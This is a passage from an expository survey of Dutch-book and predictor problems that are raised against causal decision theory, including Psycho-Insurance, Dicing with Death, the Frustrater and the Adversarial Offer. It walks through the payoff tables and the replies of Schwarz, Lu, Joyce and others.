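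Ordinary deliberation might not take her to the better equilibrium either. Suppose she gradually adjusts her confidence that she will press, like the man in Damascus. At 0.7, pressing looks forty cents better than not pressing, so she leans further towards it. At 0.9 it looks eighty cents better, and she ends up deciding to press. If she had started at 0.3, she would have moved towards not pressing. Schwarz mentions the view that an equilibrium is acceptable only if the agent could reach it by a process like this, though he prefers the best equilibrium. On that view, whether she loses money depends on where she began. Armendt holds that an agent who has to stop early should do whatever looks best at that moment, in which case she would also press if she ran out of time while *q* was above 0.5.

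### If she had not pressed after all

Schwarz then questions whether even permissive CDT allows her to settle on pressing. Suppose she has decided to press and is sure that the predictor expected it. Her decision is stable only if not pressing would have been worse, which depends on whether she would have taken the bet. If she had not pressed, his prediction would have been wrong, so betting that it was right would have cost her $1.50, while refusing the bet would have cost her nothing. She therefore has to work out whether she would still have trusted him.

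Schwarz compares her to a two-boxer in Newcomb's problem who is sure that the opaque box is empty. If the two-boxer had taken only that box, against her own judgment, she might have thought that it held a million, because the predictor is almost always right. Or she might still have thought that it was empty and concluded that the predictor had made a mistake. Schwarz doesn't find it obvious which she would have believed, but he considers the second answer defensible. When he imagines having taken only the opaque box, he does not imagine being shocked to find it empty.

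He adds someone who enjoys discovering that she was wrong about something she was sure of, and who values this at $2,000. If taking one box would have made her confident of getting $1 million, finding the box empty would have been worth $2,000 to her, more than the $1,000 she gets by taking both. She could not then rationally take both boxes. It would be strange if a false belief she might have had gave her a reason to take only one.

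On the second answer, an agent who unexpectedly did not press the button would think the predictor had been wrong about her. She would refuse the bet and end up with $0, which is better than −$0.50. Deciding to press would therefore be unstable, and even permissive CDT would not allow it.

Schwarz connects this to a general problem with sophisticated choice and with backward reasoning in game theory. The calculation of the 0.5 threshold assumed that the agent would bet whether or not she pressed. Betting is rational after a choice she expected to make. But to reason backward, she also needs to know what she would do after an unexpected and possibly irrational choice. She can't assume that her beliefs would be the same after such a choice, and she can't calculate the value of not pressing until she settles what they would be.

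There is a good case that she would still trust the predictor. She believed that he expected her to press only because she expected it herself. If she finds that she has not pressed, and he is right 99 times in 100, she should conclude that he foresaw this too. A causalist might answer that CDT keeps the past fixed when it evaluates an act, including what the agent believed about the prediction while deliberating. How plausible this answer is depends on how the predictor works. If he reads her intentions and she fails to press by accident, he may well have failed to foresee it. But Schwarz is considering a predictor who can foresee the act itself, even when she has formed no intention.

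The doubt also affects the decision not to press, which was supposed to save her. Suppose she has made that decision and is sure that the predictor expected it. If pressing would have led her to conclude that he was wrong about her, she would then have refused the bet and kept the $1 from the button, which is more than the $0.50 she gets by not pressing. So if an unexpected act would make her stop trusting the predictor, neither decision is stable, and best-equilibrium CDT can't recommend not pressing. She has to remain undecided, and she may end up pressing without ever having decided to. If she does, she will infer that he foresaw it, take the bet, and lose $0.50 for certain.

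### Who still loses the fifty cents

Schwarz argues that choosing both acts at once doesn't reliably save a causalist from the loss, because she can't settle on any of the four plans. Doing neither dominates pressing and betting, but if she decides to do neither, she becomes sure that the predictor expected her not to press, and pressing without betting would then pay $1. If she decides to press without betting, she becomes sure that he expected her to press, and doing neither would save her $1. According to Schwarz, the only equilibrium is to be evenly undecided between the two plans that include the bet. In that state she averages $0 and no plan she could choose outright looks better, but half the time she presses, bets and loses fifty cents.

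This result depends on comparing each plan with the state of indecision as a whole. A causalist who compares the plans with each other will object that, in both states, doing neither leaves her fifty cents better off than pressing and betting. The result also depends on the predictor being able to foresee how her indecision ends. Schwarz finds that if the predictor can't, she is undecided between the two plans without the bet, and neither of those guarantees a loss.

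The Dutch book works against only some causalists. The clearest victim is a permissive causalist who would keep trusting the predictor after an unexpected act and who settles on pressing. A best-equilibrium causalist with the same trust avoids the loss. Even against permissive causalists, the scheme would be a poor way to make money. When the organizer predicts correctly, he collects fifty cents from each agent who presses and pays fifty cents to each agent who doesn't. To profit, he needs most of them to settle on pressing, but permissive CDT allows them all to settle on not pressing.

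Ahmed does not appear to have answered Schwarz in print. He repeated in 2018 that CDT leads to a guaranteed loss in some sequences of choices, but that was before Schwarz wrote his commentary. Ahmed already knew of equilibrium versions of CDT when he devised the case. The index to his 2014 book lists "deliberative equilibrium" on one of the pages about Psycho-Insurance, and earlier in the book he objects to a version that Frank Arntzenius had proposed. As Schwarz relates the objection, Ahmed asks how an agent who is perfectly indifferent between two acts can be fairly confident that she will do one rather than the other, unless she has given up her agency. Schwarz replies that someone facing two equally good stacks of hay can resolve to take one and then be confident that she will.

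Ahmed objects to the claim that Paul should be 90% confident of not pressing a button he is indifferent about. His objection does not apply to an agent who decides not to press in Psycho-Insurance and would still trust the predictor if she pressed, because she expects to be a dollar better off than if she had pressed.

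## Dicing with Death: refusing to pay for a useful coin (2014)

The causalist in Psycho-Insurance loses fifty cents by accepting two offers. Ahmed's *Dicing with Death*, published in *Analysis*, gives an example in which the causalist's mistake, if she makes one, is to turn an offer down.

The example adds a merchant to Death in Damascus. A traveler faces the usual choice between Aleppo and Damascus. The journey to Aleppo is free, and Death's predictions are very rarely wrong. For a small fee, the merchant will toss a fair coin to decide for her, with heads meaning Aleppo and tails meaning Damascus. Death has foreseen whether she will accept the offer, but he can't foresee how the coin will land.

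Lu (2018), in *On Dicing with Death*, reproduces Ahmed's payoffs, in which survival is worth 10 and death 0. With *d* for the merchant's fee, they are:

| | Death in Aleppo, heads | Death in Aleppo, tails | Death in Damascus, heads | Death in Damascus, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Stay in Damascus | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Pay for the coin | −*d* | 10 − *d* | 10 − *d* | −*d* |

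If the traveler picks a city herself, she will almost certainly die. If she pays for the coin, she has an even chance of surviving. Ahmed thinks she should obviously pay, but under CDT she should refuse, however small the fee. The merchant therefore earns money only from people who reject CDT. The objection to CDT is that it leads her to refuse a valuable hedge.

### Why the coin never comes out best

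Let *p* be her probability that Death is in Damascus. The coin is fair and Death can't foresee it, so it gives her an even chance of missing him wherever he is. The causal values are:

Go to Aleppo: 10 × *p*

Stay in Damascus: 10 × (1 − *p*)

Pay for the coin: 5 − *d*

The first two values always add up to 10, so at least one city is worth 5 or more. The coin is worth less than 5 if it costs anything. No value of *p* makes the coin the best option, so thinking longer won't lead her to choose it. Risk aversion wouldn't change her choice either, because by her own probabilities the better city gives her at least as good a chance of living as the coin does, without the fee.

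An evidentialist values each city at 10 × (1 − *a*) if Death is right with probability *a*, and the coin still at 5 − *d*, so she will pay any fee below 10 × *a* − 5. That limit is 1 if Death is right 60% of the time and 4.9, almost half the value of her life, if he is right 99% of the time. At 99% accuracy, about 50 in every 100 people who buy the coin survive, compared with one in 100 of those who choose a city themselves.

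Soares and Levinstein value a life at $1,000 and price the coin at $1. Causal decision theory values buying the coin and following it at $499. It values going to the city where Death is less likely to be at $500 or more, so the causalist refuses the coin. In this version, Death always correctly predicts where people who refuse the coin will go, so the causalist saves $1 but gives up an even chance of living.

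Her refusal follows from an ordinary feature of expected utility. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, explains that tossing a coin between two options is normally worth the average of the two, so it can't be worth more than the better one. Standard decision theory therefore allows an agent to randomize when she is indifferent, but never requires it. Zollman also points out that the traveler wants randomness only to keep Death from knowing where she is going, and that setting off for Aleppo in some other way he couldn't foresee would serve her just as well. Under the causal rule, being unpredictable adds nothing to an option's expected utility, because Death has already made his prediction.

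### What she does instead

If the traveler is sure she is going to one city, she prefers the coin to that city but, as in the original story, prefers the other city to both. If she is sure she will buy the coin, she believes that Death had to guess where she would go. Each city is then worth 5 to her, so she would rather go straight to one of them and keep her money.

Lu shows that adding the coin doesn't change where gradual deliberation ends. The coin is always worth less than the better city, so the probability that the traveler buys it falls to zero, and she ends up evenly divided between Aleppo and Damascus.

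Causalists answer Egan that an agent's probabilities change as she deliberates, but that answer doesn't work for Dicing with Death. *Regret and instability in causal decision theory* (Joyce 2012) discusses a version of Egan's case of the would-be murderer with bad aim, in which an agent is deciding whether to shoot a tyrant. A hit is worth 10, a miss −30 and not shooting 0. One person in five has a brain lesion that makes people more willing to shoot and makes them miss. By her initial probabilities, shooting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, so CDT seems to recommend it. But given that she shoots, her probability of having the lesion is two in three.

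Joyce compares an agent who shoots at once to a blackjack player who asks for another card without looking at the face-down card she already has. Both act before using all their free evidence, and Joyce thinks CDT forbids this. When the agent sees that shooting looks best, she gains evidence that she will shoot, and hence that she has the lesion. Once she has taken this into account, she assigns a probability of 0.25 to having the lesion and is indifferent between shooting and not shooting.

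Joyce's requirement keeps the agent from acting on an estimate that she had good reason to revise. It doesn't help the traveler, because causal decision theory ranks the coin below another option whatever probabilities she ends up with. Ahmed's example is therefore harder to answer than Egan's, at least for causalists who rely on deliberation.

They also disagree about what the traveler should do once she is evenly divided. Lu reports that William Harper thinks she must leave the choice to chance, in proportion to her inclinations, and so will have reasoned her way into "becoming a chance device", and that Joyce lets her pick either city in any way she likes, although she has no reason to pick that city over the other. According to Soares and Levinstein, Frank Arntzenius thinks that CDT tells her only what to believe about her choice.

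Lu asks why, if Harper is right, she would pay for something she can do in her head for free. She could also toss the penny she was going to give the merchant. This is a good reply if Death can't foresee these free methods. To make the merchant's coin worth buying, Ahmed has to assume that Death can foresee every other way she might break the tie.

### Can Death foresee how she breaks the tie?

Schwarz, in a post also called *Dicing with death*, considers four versions of the story, depending on whether Death can foresee the coin and whether he can foresee how the traveler's indecision ends. He treats Death as practically infallible about everything he can foresee. At first he also accepts the usual view that a causalist should remain undecided. The average results are:

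| What Death can foresee | Causalist | Evidentialist |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | Stays undecided: 5 | Buys the coin: 5 − *d* |
| The coin only | Stays undecided: 5 | Goes to either city: 0 |
| The tie-break only | Stays undecided: 0 | Buys the coin: 5 − *d* |
| Both | Stays undecided: 0 | Goes to either city: 0 |

The causalist does better in the two versions where Death can't foresee the tie-break, and Schwarz counts both against EDT. The evidentialist does better only in the version Ahmed had in mind, where Death can foresee the tie-break but not the coin.

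This tally is less favorable to CDT than it looks. It assumes that the causalist can end up undecided and let chance settle the choice, while the evidentialist can only choose a city or buy the coin. If the evidentialist could also choose to stay undecided, she would do so whenever Death couldn't foresee where she would end up, because people who do that survive half the time. She would then match the causalist in both of those versions. In any case, Ahmed needs only one version in which CDT gives bad advice.

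Lu doubts that Ahmed's version makes sense, because if the traveler can't know how she will break the tie, it is unclear how Death could have known in advance. Lu considers two explanations. Death might have extrapolated from her past behavior, but being hunted by Death is so unlike her ordinary life that her past wouldn't show what she does in this situation. He might instead have simulated her reasoning, starting from the same beliefs and desires, but the simulation would become evenly divided, just as she does, and he still wouldn't know which city she ends up in.

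The second argument assumes that if the traveler can't foresee the outcome, a simulation can't either. When her reasons are tied, something in her brain still sends her to one city, and it may work in a regular way that she can't observe. Soares and Levinstein call such a process a pseudo-random coin, which looks random to the traveler even though Death knows how it will land. If Death simulated her whole brain, and not only her reasons, he could foresee how she would break the tie but still be unable to foresee a truly indeterministic coin. So Ahmed's story is far-fetched, but Lu has not shown that it is incoherent.

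### When no decision is stable

Schwarz then asks whether a causalist in Ahmed's version should remain undecided. In the model of deliberation that causalists have taken from Brian Skyrms, indecision is worth the average value of the options the agent is divided between, weighted by how strongly she leans towards each. If she is evenly divided between two cities that are each worth 5, her indecision is also worth 5, so she has no reason to leave it.

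This can't be right if someone punishes indecision. If Death can foresee how the traveler will break the tie, then as long as she is undecided between the cities, she knows that she will die. Her indecision is worth nothing. But she doesn't know which city Death is in, so by the causal rule each city is still worth 5. If Death never errs about anything except the coin, the values are:

| Her state | Value of that state | Aleppo | Damascus | Coin |
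|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decided on Aleppo | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 − *d* |
| Decided on Damascus | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 − *d* |
| Evenly undecided between the cities | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 − *d* |
| Decided on the coin | 5 − *d* | 5 | 5 | 5 − *d* |

In every row, some option is worth more than the state she is in, and the same is true of the mixtures the table leaves out. Let *g* be her inclination to go to Aleppo and *c* her inclination to buy the coin. She can survive only by using the coin, so her state is worth *c* × (5 − *d*). Going straight to Damascus is worth 10 × *g* + 5 × *c*, which is higher unless *g* and *c* are both zero. If both are zero, she is certain to stay in Damascus, and going to Aleppo is worth 10. So the problem has no equilibrium.

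In Psycho-Insurance, a predictor who could foresee how the agent would break a tie made her indecision worth fifty cents more than either option, so she had no reason to stop being undecided. The traveler's indecision, by contrast, is worth 5 less than either city. Death in Damascus also has no equilibrium if Death can foresee the tie-break, even without the merchant.

If this is right, CDT recommends nothing to the traveler, not even that she stay undecided. Schwarz finds this awkward but thinks it fits the case. He asks the reader to imagine that the merchant asks for her arms instead of a small sum. An evidentialist agrees as long as her arms are worth less to her than half her life. But if the traveler is fairly certain that she will agree, she should also think that Death had to guess, and going straight to Aleppo then seems to give her the same chance of survival while letting her keep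 her arms. Schwarz suggests that buying the coin looks rational because people assume that one of the three options must be rational, and going straight to either city clearly isn't.

The higher price makes it easier to see why a decision to buy the coin is unstable. Suppose her arms are worth 4. Once she has decided to pay, she values her state at 1 and going to either city at 5. But if she then goes to Aleppo, Death has foreseen that too, and she dies. Aleppo seemed to offer an even chance of living, but only as long as she didn't go there. Someone who would give up her arms for an even chance of living still has a reason to pay, and the example gives her no reason to prefer a city. Schwarz himself says that deciding on the coin is the best of the unstable states.

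In *Decision problems without equilibria*, he asks again what CDT should say in such cases. Perhaps every choice is irrational, or the theory gives no answer, or it is indeterminate what is rational. But he wants decision theory to provide instructions for building an ideal agent, and instructions that don't cover every case are not much use. The remaining possibility is a backup rule for choosing among unstable states. If the rule picked the state with the highest value, the traveler would buy the coin as long as it cost less than 5. But the rule would then favor buying because of what happens to people who buy coins, which is the evidentialist's reason.

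A backup rule seems sensible in a variation in which Death always foresees where an undecided traveler will end up but predicts outright decisions correctly only 60% of the time. Picking either city then gives the traveler a 40% chance of living, while staying undecided gives her no chance. Schwarz is tempted to say that she should just pick one, even though she will immediately think the other would have been better.

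But he also describes a case in which a rule that applies only when there is no equilibrium would be little help. The god Dionysos has probably foreseen whether the traveler will go to Aleppo, Damascus or Homs. If he expects her in Aleppo or Damascus, he will meet her there and subject her to something mildly unpleasant. If he expects her in Homs, he will gas the other two cities. Another god tortures her if she goes to Homs, whatever Dionysos foresaw. The payoffs are:

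| | He foresaw Aleppo | He foresaw Damascus | He foresaw Homs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | −1 | 0 | −25 |
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | −1 | −25 |
| Go to Homs | −10 | −10 | −20 |

Homs is ratifiable because, if the traveler has decided to go there, the gas is probably on its way, and torture is better than dying. Neither of the other cities is ratifiable, and indecision between them isn't stable. So a causalist who insists on an equilibrium should go to Homs and be tortured, although she could have expected a loss of only about 1. Schwarz can imagine defending this as he defends two-boxing, since Dionysos has already made his preparations, but he is unsure. If the backup rule applied only to problems without an equilibrium, the traveler could go to Aleppo or Damascus when Homs wasn't an option, but not once someone added it.

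Dmitri Gallow objects in the comments on this post that there is an equilibrium in Death in Damascus after all. Even if being undecided is a third option that brings certain death, it is still an equilibrium for the agent to give that option no probability and each city a probability of one half. But Gallow can't see how this differs from being undecided, so the theory would both require and forbid the same state. Schwarz agrees that indecision isn't another option, but replies that a theory that allows deliberation to end in indecision has to take into account the harm that indecision will do her.

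Schwarz's argument is stronger, because an agent who knows that her indecision will kill her can't reasonably value it at 5. But a causalist might follow Arntzenius and say that the equilibrium is only a set of beliefs about what the agent will do. This avoids the problem of valuing indecision, but the agent still ranks the coin below both cities.

### The goalkeeper who shuts his eyes

Lu thinks the traveler should refuse the coin even if Ahmed's story makes sense, and that the intuition in favor of paying for it comes from confusing two situations. In the first, a soccer player is about to take a penalty against a goalkeeper who saves 99% of penalties by watching the kicker's face and muscles. She has a gadget that will randomize the direction of her shot at the last moment, but using it will leave a small scar. She should obviously use it, and CDT agrees, because the goalkeeper hasn't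 made his prediction yet and the gadget stops him from reading her.

In Lu's second case, the goalkeeper predicts the player's shot as soon as she walks onto the field, then shuts his eyes and still saves 99% of shots. Lu's intuition is that the gadget will now scar the player without helping her. The traveler is in the same position, because Death made his prediction long ago. Lu suggests that people who want the traveler to buy the coin are imagining that Death is still watching her.

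The two cases show what difference timing makes to a causalist, but they don't explain the intuition away. Suppose players who choose a side score against the second goalkeeper once in 100 attempts, while players who use the gadget score half the time. A player who knew this might well want the gadget, even if she had no idea how the goalkeeper stopped so many shots. Lu's verdict will appeal mainly to people who already think only the effects of an act matter.

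Lu concedes that causalists will do badly if the story makes sense and they have no free way to randomize. But Lu argues that their options are bad, and that rationality requires only that they make the best of them. Causalists say the same about Newcomb's problem, where the two-boxer usually faces an empty box and the one-boxer a full one. The reply is weaker here, because everyone who meets Death has one safe city and one fatal city, whether or not she buys the coin, so the causalist's options are no worse than anyone else's. She can say that she didn't know which city was safe, but she knew that she would almost certainly choose the fatal one.

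A buyer can also be content with her choice after the toss. If the coin lands heads, she knows that she is going to Aleppo, but she learns nothing about where Death is, so she has no reason to change her mind. Zollman adds that this depends on when Death stops reading her mind. If Death could also foresee her following the coin's instruction, she would want to toss another coin.

### Does CDT leave out a dependency?

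Soares and Levinstein think the traveler refuses the coin because CDT overlooks one way the world depends on her choice. A causalist weighs what they call dependency hypotheses, which are claims about what would happen under each of her options. In her hypotheses, Death's location stays the same whatever she does, so if she goes to Aleppo and dies, she can truly say that she would have lived if she had stayed. They think this should give her little comfort. They argue that if she had stayed without using the coin, Death would have been in Damascus, because he predicts her by running the same decision procedure she uses. They call CDT's dependency hypotheses "impoverished" for leaving this out.

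They propose that she should choose as though she were setting the output of that procedure, both in her own head and in Death's. If the output is to go to either city, Death will be there too. If the output is to buy the coin, she has an even chance of avoiding him, so she buys it. They admit that this proposal needs a theory of what would be true if a mathematical function had a different output, and that nobody has a complete one.

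A causalist who takes both boxes can't accept their diagnosis for this case only, unless she explains why she holds the past prediction fixed in Newcomb's problem but not in this one. If Death's location depends on the traveler's choice in the relevant sense, the contents of the opaque box depend on the player's choice in the same sense, and their theory recommends taking one box.

Soares and Levinstein also allow that some other version of CDT might recommend the coin. They therefore add a case that they think no standard version can handle. The traveler may go to Aleppo or Damascus for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Escaping Death is worth $1,000 to her. If he meets her on Olympus, she dies but gets to talk with the gods, which is worth $1,501, so she comes out $500 ahead. The payoffs are:

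| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Wherever Death is, at least one of the cities pays more than Olympus, so a causalist never climbs it. She goes to one of the cities, where Death is waiting, and gets nothing, while someone who climbs Olympus gets $500.

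This case tests more versions of CDT than the coin does, but it is less likely to persuade a causalist. Climbing Olympus is dominated, just as one-boxing is, so she can defend her refusal to climb in the same way. Neither city dominates the coin, because the coin would save her in some states where going to Aleppo would kill her, and in others where staying in Damascus would. To defend refusing the coin, she therefore has to rely on an average rather than on some particular city being sure to be better. She computes that average with probabilities that give her a good chance of living in at least one city, although she knows that she will almost certainly die in whichever one she chooses.

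Most later authors have taken the case as a reason to revise the rule. Lu noted in 2018 that the few papers to discuss it mostly accepted Ahmed's conclusion. The abstracts in PhilArchive's *Citations of Dicing with death* include several new theories meant to handle both Newcomb's problem and unstable cases. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, for instance, Kment holds that Newcomb's problem supports CDT and Ahmed's examples support EDT, so neither theory can be right. *Frustration and Delay*, an unpublished paper by Ahmed that is also on the list, restates the charge of refusing a good offer in terms of money. In it, a causalist turns down a free $1,000, even though she can foresee that this will leave her $1,000 poorer and no better off in any other way.

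## The Adversarial Offer: buying a box at an expected loss (2021)

The traveler who refuses the merchant's coin will probably die, but she doesn't lose any money. In the Adversarial Offer, which Oesterheld and Conitzer published in 2021, a causal decision theorist makes a single decision to pay a dollar for a box worth seventy-five cents on average, even though he could decline for free. Two earlier cases came close to this one.

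### The Frustrater

Spencer and Wells (2017), in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, describe an agent who may take box A, box B or an envelope that holds $40. The two boxes together hold $100. A reliable predictor, who wants to frustrate her, divided that money between them yesterday:

| | He predicted A | He predicted B | He predicted the envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | $0 | $100 | $50 |
| Take B | $100 | $0 | $50 |
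| Take the envelope | $40 | $40 | $40 |

In every column the first two payoffs add up to $100, so the causal values of A and B also add up to $100, whatever the agent's probabilities are. At least one box is therefore worth $50 or more, so CDT never recommends the envelope, which pays $40. But if the predictor is right 90% of the time and spreads his errors evenly, people who take a box average $7.50.

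The argument has the same form as the one about the merchant's coin, except that the coin is a gamble and the envelope pays the same amount in every state. Spencer and Wells assume that the agent can't randomize, or that the predictor would detect it and punish her. In their everyday version, a commuter can drive home on either of two highways or take a ferry. Each day one highway is slightly faster than the ferry and the other is much slower, but which is which varies. She believes that other commuters think as she does, so whichever highway she picks is probably the slow one.

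Spencer and Wells think the agent should take the envelope, although they also think she should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. They extend their argument with a variant in which she presses one of two buttons with either hand. One button pays $100 and the other nothing, and she gets another $5 for using her right hand. The predictor puts the $100 behind the button he expects her not to press. His predictions are correct for 90% of right-handed presses but only half of left-handed ones. Pressing either button with the right hand dominates pressing the same button with the left, but people who use their right hand average $15 and those who use their left average $50. Spencer and Wells conclude that she should use her left hand, and that the dominance principle behind the usual argument for two-boxing is therefore false.

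They still defend two-boxing, but for a different reason. On their view, an agent should maximize causal expected utility only when that aim can guide her, which requires her to know both what she will choose and that it has the highest causal expected utility. A two-boxer can know both, but someone facing the Frustrater can't, because as soon as she is confident that she will take A, B has the higher causal expected utility. They add that one-boxers get rich because they choose in rooms that contain a million dollars, whereas everyone who faces the two buttons chooses in a room that contains $105. The right-handed agent therefore can't explain her poverty the way two-boxers usually explain theirs.

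It is hard to find a theory that recommends both two-boxing in Newcomb's problem and taking the envelope in the Frustrater. Borchert and Spencer, in *Newcomb, Frustrated*, combine the two problems by doubling the money in the boxes to $200 and letting the agent either take the envelope for free or pay $20 for it. A second predictor has added $40 to the envelope and to each box if he foresaw that she would pay. Someone who accepts two-boxing shouldn't pay $20 just because a predictor has rewarded people who pay, and someone who would take the envelope in the Frustrater shouldn't take a box, which leaves the free envelope. But EDT favors paying, which brings $60 instead of $40, and CDT favors one of the boxes. Borchert and Spencer show that no weighted average of the two kinds of expected utility ranks the free envelope first. They also test two theories designed partly to give both verdicts,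 but Dmitri Gallow's recommends a box and Spencer's own recommends paying. A causalist who accepts that she should take the envelope in the Frustrater therefore can't assume that some other rule will still let her take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

The agent in the Frustrater passes up $40 but leaves no poorer than she arrived, so, as Oesterheld and Conitzer point out, the case does not produce an expected financial loss. It would if every payoff were $40 lower. Taking the envelope would then amount to walking away, an empty box would cost the agent $40, and CDT would still rank one of the boxes first.

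A game that Stuart Armstrong described on an online forum already includes losses. The player says "zero", "one" or "leave". If she names the number that a nearly perfect predictor has predicted, she loses one unit and plays again. If she names the other number, she gains three units and the game ends. Whatever she believes about the prediction, at least one number has a 50% or better chance of differing from it. Naming that number has an expected value of at least 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1, while leaving is worth 0, so a causal decision theorist stays and keeps losing.

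Oesterheld and Conitzer's argument uses the same reasoning as Armstrong's, but Armstrong's calculation covers only the current round of a repeated game. A causalist who foresaw a long run of defeats could count them as an effect of staying in the game, and might leave for that reason. Nobody in Armstrong's game profits from her losses, either. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a single sale, so there are no later rounds to consider, and the seller has a reason to make the offer because he keeps the buyer's money.

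### The buyer's calculation and the seller's

In the Adversarial Offer, a seller offers two boxes, B1 and B2, for $1 each. The buyer may take one or neither, but not both. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both of them believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75. The buyer is risk-neutral, which means that he cares only about the average amount of money he will have, and he has no coin or other random device that the seller can't predict. After the price of the box, his payoffs are:

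| | She predicted B1 | She predicted B2 | She predicted no purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy B1 | −$1 | $2 | $2 |
| Buy B2 | $2 | −$1 | $2 |
| Buy nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be his probabilities that she predicted he would buy B1 and B2, and *p*₀ his probability that she predicted he would buy nothing. These three cover every possibility, so:

*p*₀ + *p*₁ + *p*₂ = 1

B1 holds money unless she predicted that he would buy it, and the same goes for B2:

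P(money in B1) = *p*₀ + *p*₂

P(money in B2) = *p*₀ + *p*₁

Adding these together gives:

P(money in B1) + P(money in B2) = 2*p*₀ + *p*₁ + *p*₂ = 1 + *p*₀

This sum is at least 1, because *p*₀ can't be negative. Two numbers that add up to 1 or more can't both be below one half, so at least one box has a probability of one half or more of holding money. The causal expected utility of buying a box is $3 times that probability, minus the $1 price. For at least one box it is therefore:

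$3 × P(money in the box) − $1 ≥ $3 × 0.5 − $1 = $0.50

Buying nothing is worth $0, so CDT ranks a purchase above it. Suppose the buyer's initial probabilities are *p*₀ = 0.2, *p*₁ = 0.5 and *p*₂ = 0.3. B1 then has a 0.5 probability of holding money and an expected value of $0.50 after subtracting its price, while B2 has a 0.7 probability of holding money and an expected value of $1.10. If he acts on these figures, he buys B2.

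The seller always leaves money in at least one box, so whatever probabilities the buyer assigns to the boxes' contents, at least one box will seem worth its price. The proof doesn't use the accuracy of the seller's predictions.

The seller's profit does depend on her accuracy. If the buyer takes a box, it holds money only if she predicted wrongly, which has a probability of 0.25. Her average gain is:

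$1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25

If a hundred people each buy a box for $1, the seller takes in $100. About 25 of them find $3 inside, so she pays out about $75 and keeps about $25. An evidentialist uses the same 0.25 chance of finding $3 when deciding whether to buy, so he values buying either box at −$0.25 and buys neither.

This is only an expected loss, because a quarter of the buyers end up $2 ahead. But it is voluntary in a way that the losses in Newcomb's problem, Newcomb Insurance and the Frustrater are not, because the buyer could have kept his dollar without giving up anything he already had. The causalist can't defend the purchase by dominance, since each box does worse than buying nothing in one of the three states, so his only argument for buying is the expected payoff he calculates.

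### After the buyer has paid

Once the causalist has bought B2, he accepts the evidential probabilities a critic would use to measure his loss, so he can't object to them. He knows which box he chose, and after updating on that fact he thinks B2 is empty with probability 0.75. The box he just paid a dollar for is worth seventy-five cents to him, and he agrees with the seller that he overpaid. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that he could have foreseen this before buying, and that the seller doesn't have to be an evidentialist, because a causalist seller who predicts well enough has the same incentive to make the offer.

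So the disagreement between buyer and seller lasts only until the buyer pays, which makes it harder for him to say that the critic has used the wrong probabilities. He can still say that they were the wrong ones to *choose* by, as the two-boxer does when she expects the opaque box to be empty. But the buyer wishes he had taken the other box, because if B2 is probably empty because the seller expected him to buy it, then B1 probably holds $3. The two-boxer has no such regret, since taking only the opaque box would have left her with $1,000 less.

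Another objection is that the seller knows which box she filled and the buyer doesn't. A bookie in a Dutch book is supposed to know no more than the bettor. A bookie who knows more can win money from perfectly rational people, just as someone with inside information can profit from careful investors.

Oesterheld and Conitzer answer this objection by having an outside predictor fill the boxes by the same rule and give them to the seller, who never looks inside. She and the buyer then have the same information about the contents. Before the purchase, neither knows which box is empty, and afterwards both think that the one he bought is empty with probability 0.75. The seller still sells a box with an expected value of $0.75 for $1. She only needs to know how accurate the predictor is, which the buyer also knows.

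The change doesn't make the buyer as well informed as the predictor, but he already knows enough to work out that buying will lose him 25 cents on average.

### Which moment counts

Schwarz denies that CDT recommends a purchase. He says in *More troublesome sequential choices* that Oesterheld and Conitzer assume an agent evaluates her options by the probabilities she had before deliberating. He prefers a version of CDT in which an option must maximize expected utility at the time of choice. Oesterheld and Conitzer say only that the buyer uses the probability he had before updating on his own decision.

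The definition of causal expected utility doesn't settle this, because an agent's unconditional probabilities depend on what she expects to do. Orthodox CDT's advice can therefore change as she makes up her mind, which is why Gallow calls it unstable in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*.

In the example, the buyer initially values B2 at $1.10. As he leans towards buying it, he becomes more confident that the seller expected him to, and its value falls. Once he decides on B2, he values it at −$0.25. B1 now looks much better, but if he decided on B1 instead, he would value it at −$0.25 too. Deciding to buy nothing doesn't help, because he would then think that the seller probably expected this and filled both boxes, which would make each box worth at least $1.25 to him.

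On Schwarz's reading, then, the buyer can't rationally buy either box, and he can't rationally decline them both. He should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how his indecision will end, she has to guess which box he will take. Half the time he finds $3, so he averages:

0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

He makes a profit on average, while an evidentialist who buys nothing makes none. Schwarz concludes that the causalist does better in this version.

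This is a good answer to a seller who can predict firm decisions but not how people break ties. It doesn't answer the case Oesterheld and Conitzer describe, in which her prediction about this buyer is right with probability 0.75 and he has no random device she can't predict. If he is sure to buy a box and she can only guess which, she is right half the time. She might still predict 75% of customers correctly overall, but then the buyer shouldn't apply that figure to himself.

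Schwarz's reading also helps the causalist less than it seems to. The inequality in the proof holds for any probabilities, so at every moment of deliberation, including the last, buying some box has an expected value of at least $0.50 for the buyer, while declining has an expected value of zero. Thinking longer changes which box looks best, but it never makes declining look best. Schwarz rules out a purchase by also requiring that an option still be best once the buyer has settled on it, and declining fails that requirement too.

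A causalist who rejects the requirement can buy a box. Under Armendt's rule for agents who run out of time, a buyer whose offer is about to expire should take whichever box looks better at that point. Oesterheld and Conitzer's claim about what CDT prescribes is therefore right for some causalists, who can include people who learn from their own deliberation.

### If the seller foresees how indecision ends

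Suppose now that the seller can predict where an undecided buyer will end up just as well as she predicts a firm decision. To get exact figures, suppose also that her errors fall evenly on the two options he doesn't take. The values, rounded to the nearest cent, are:

| His state | What he expects to get | Value of B1 | Value of B2 | Value of declining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decided on B1 | −$0.25 | −$0.25 | $1.63 | $0 |
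| Decided on B2 | −$0.25 | $1.63 | −$0.25 | $0 |
| Evenly undecided between the boxes | −$0.25 | $0.69 | $0.69 | $0 |
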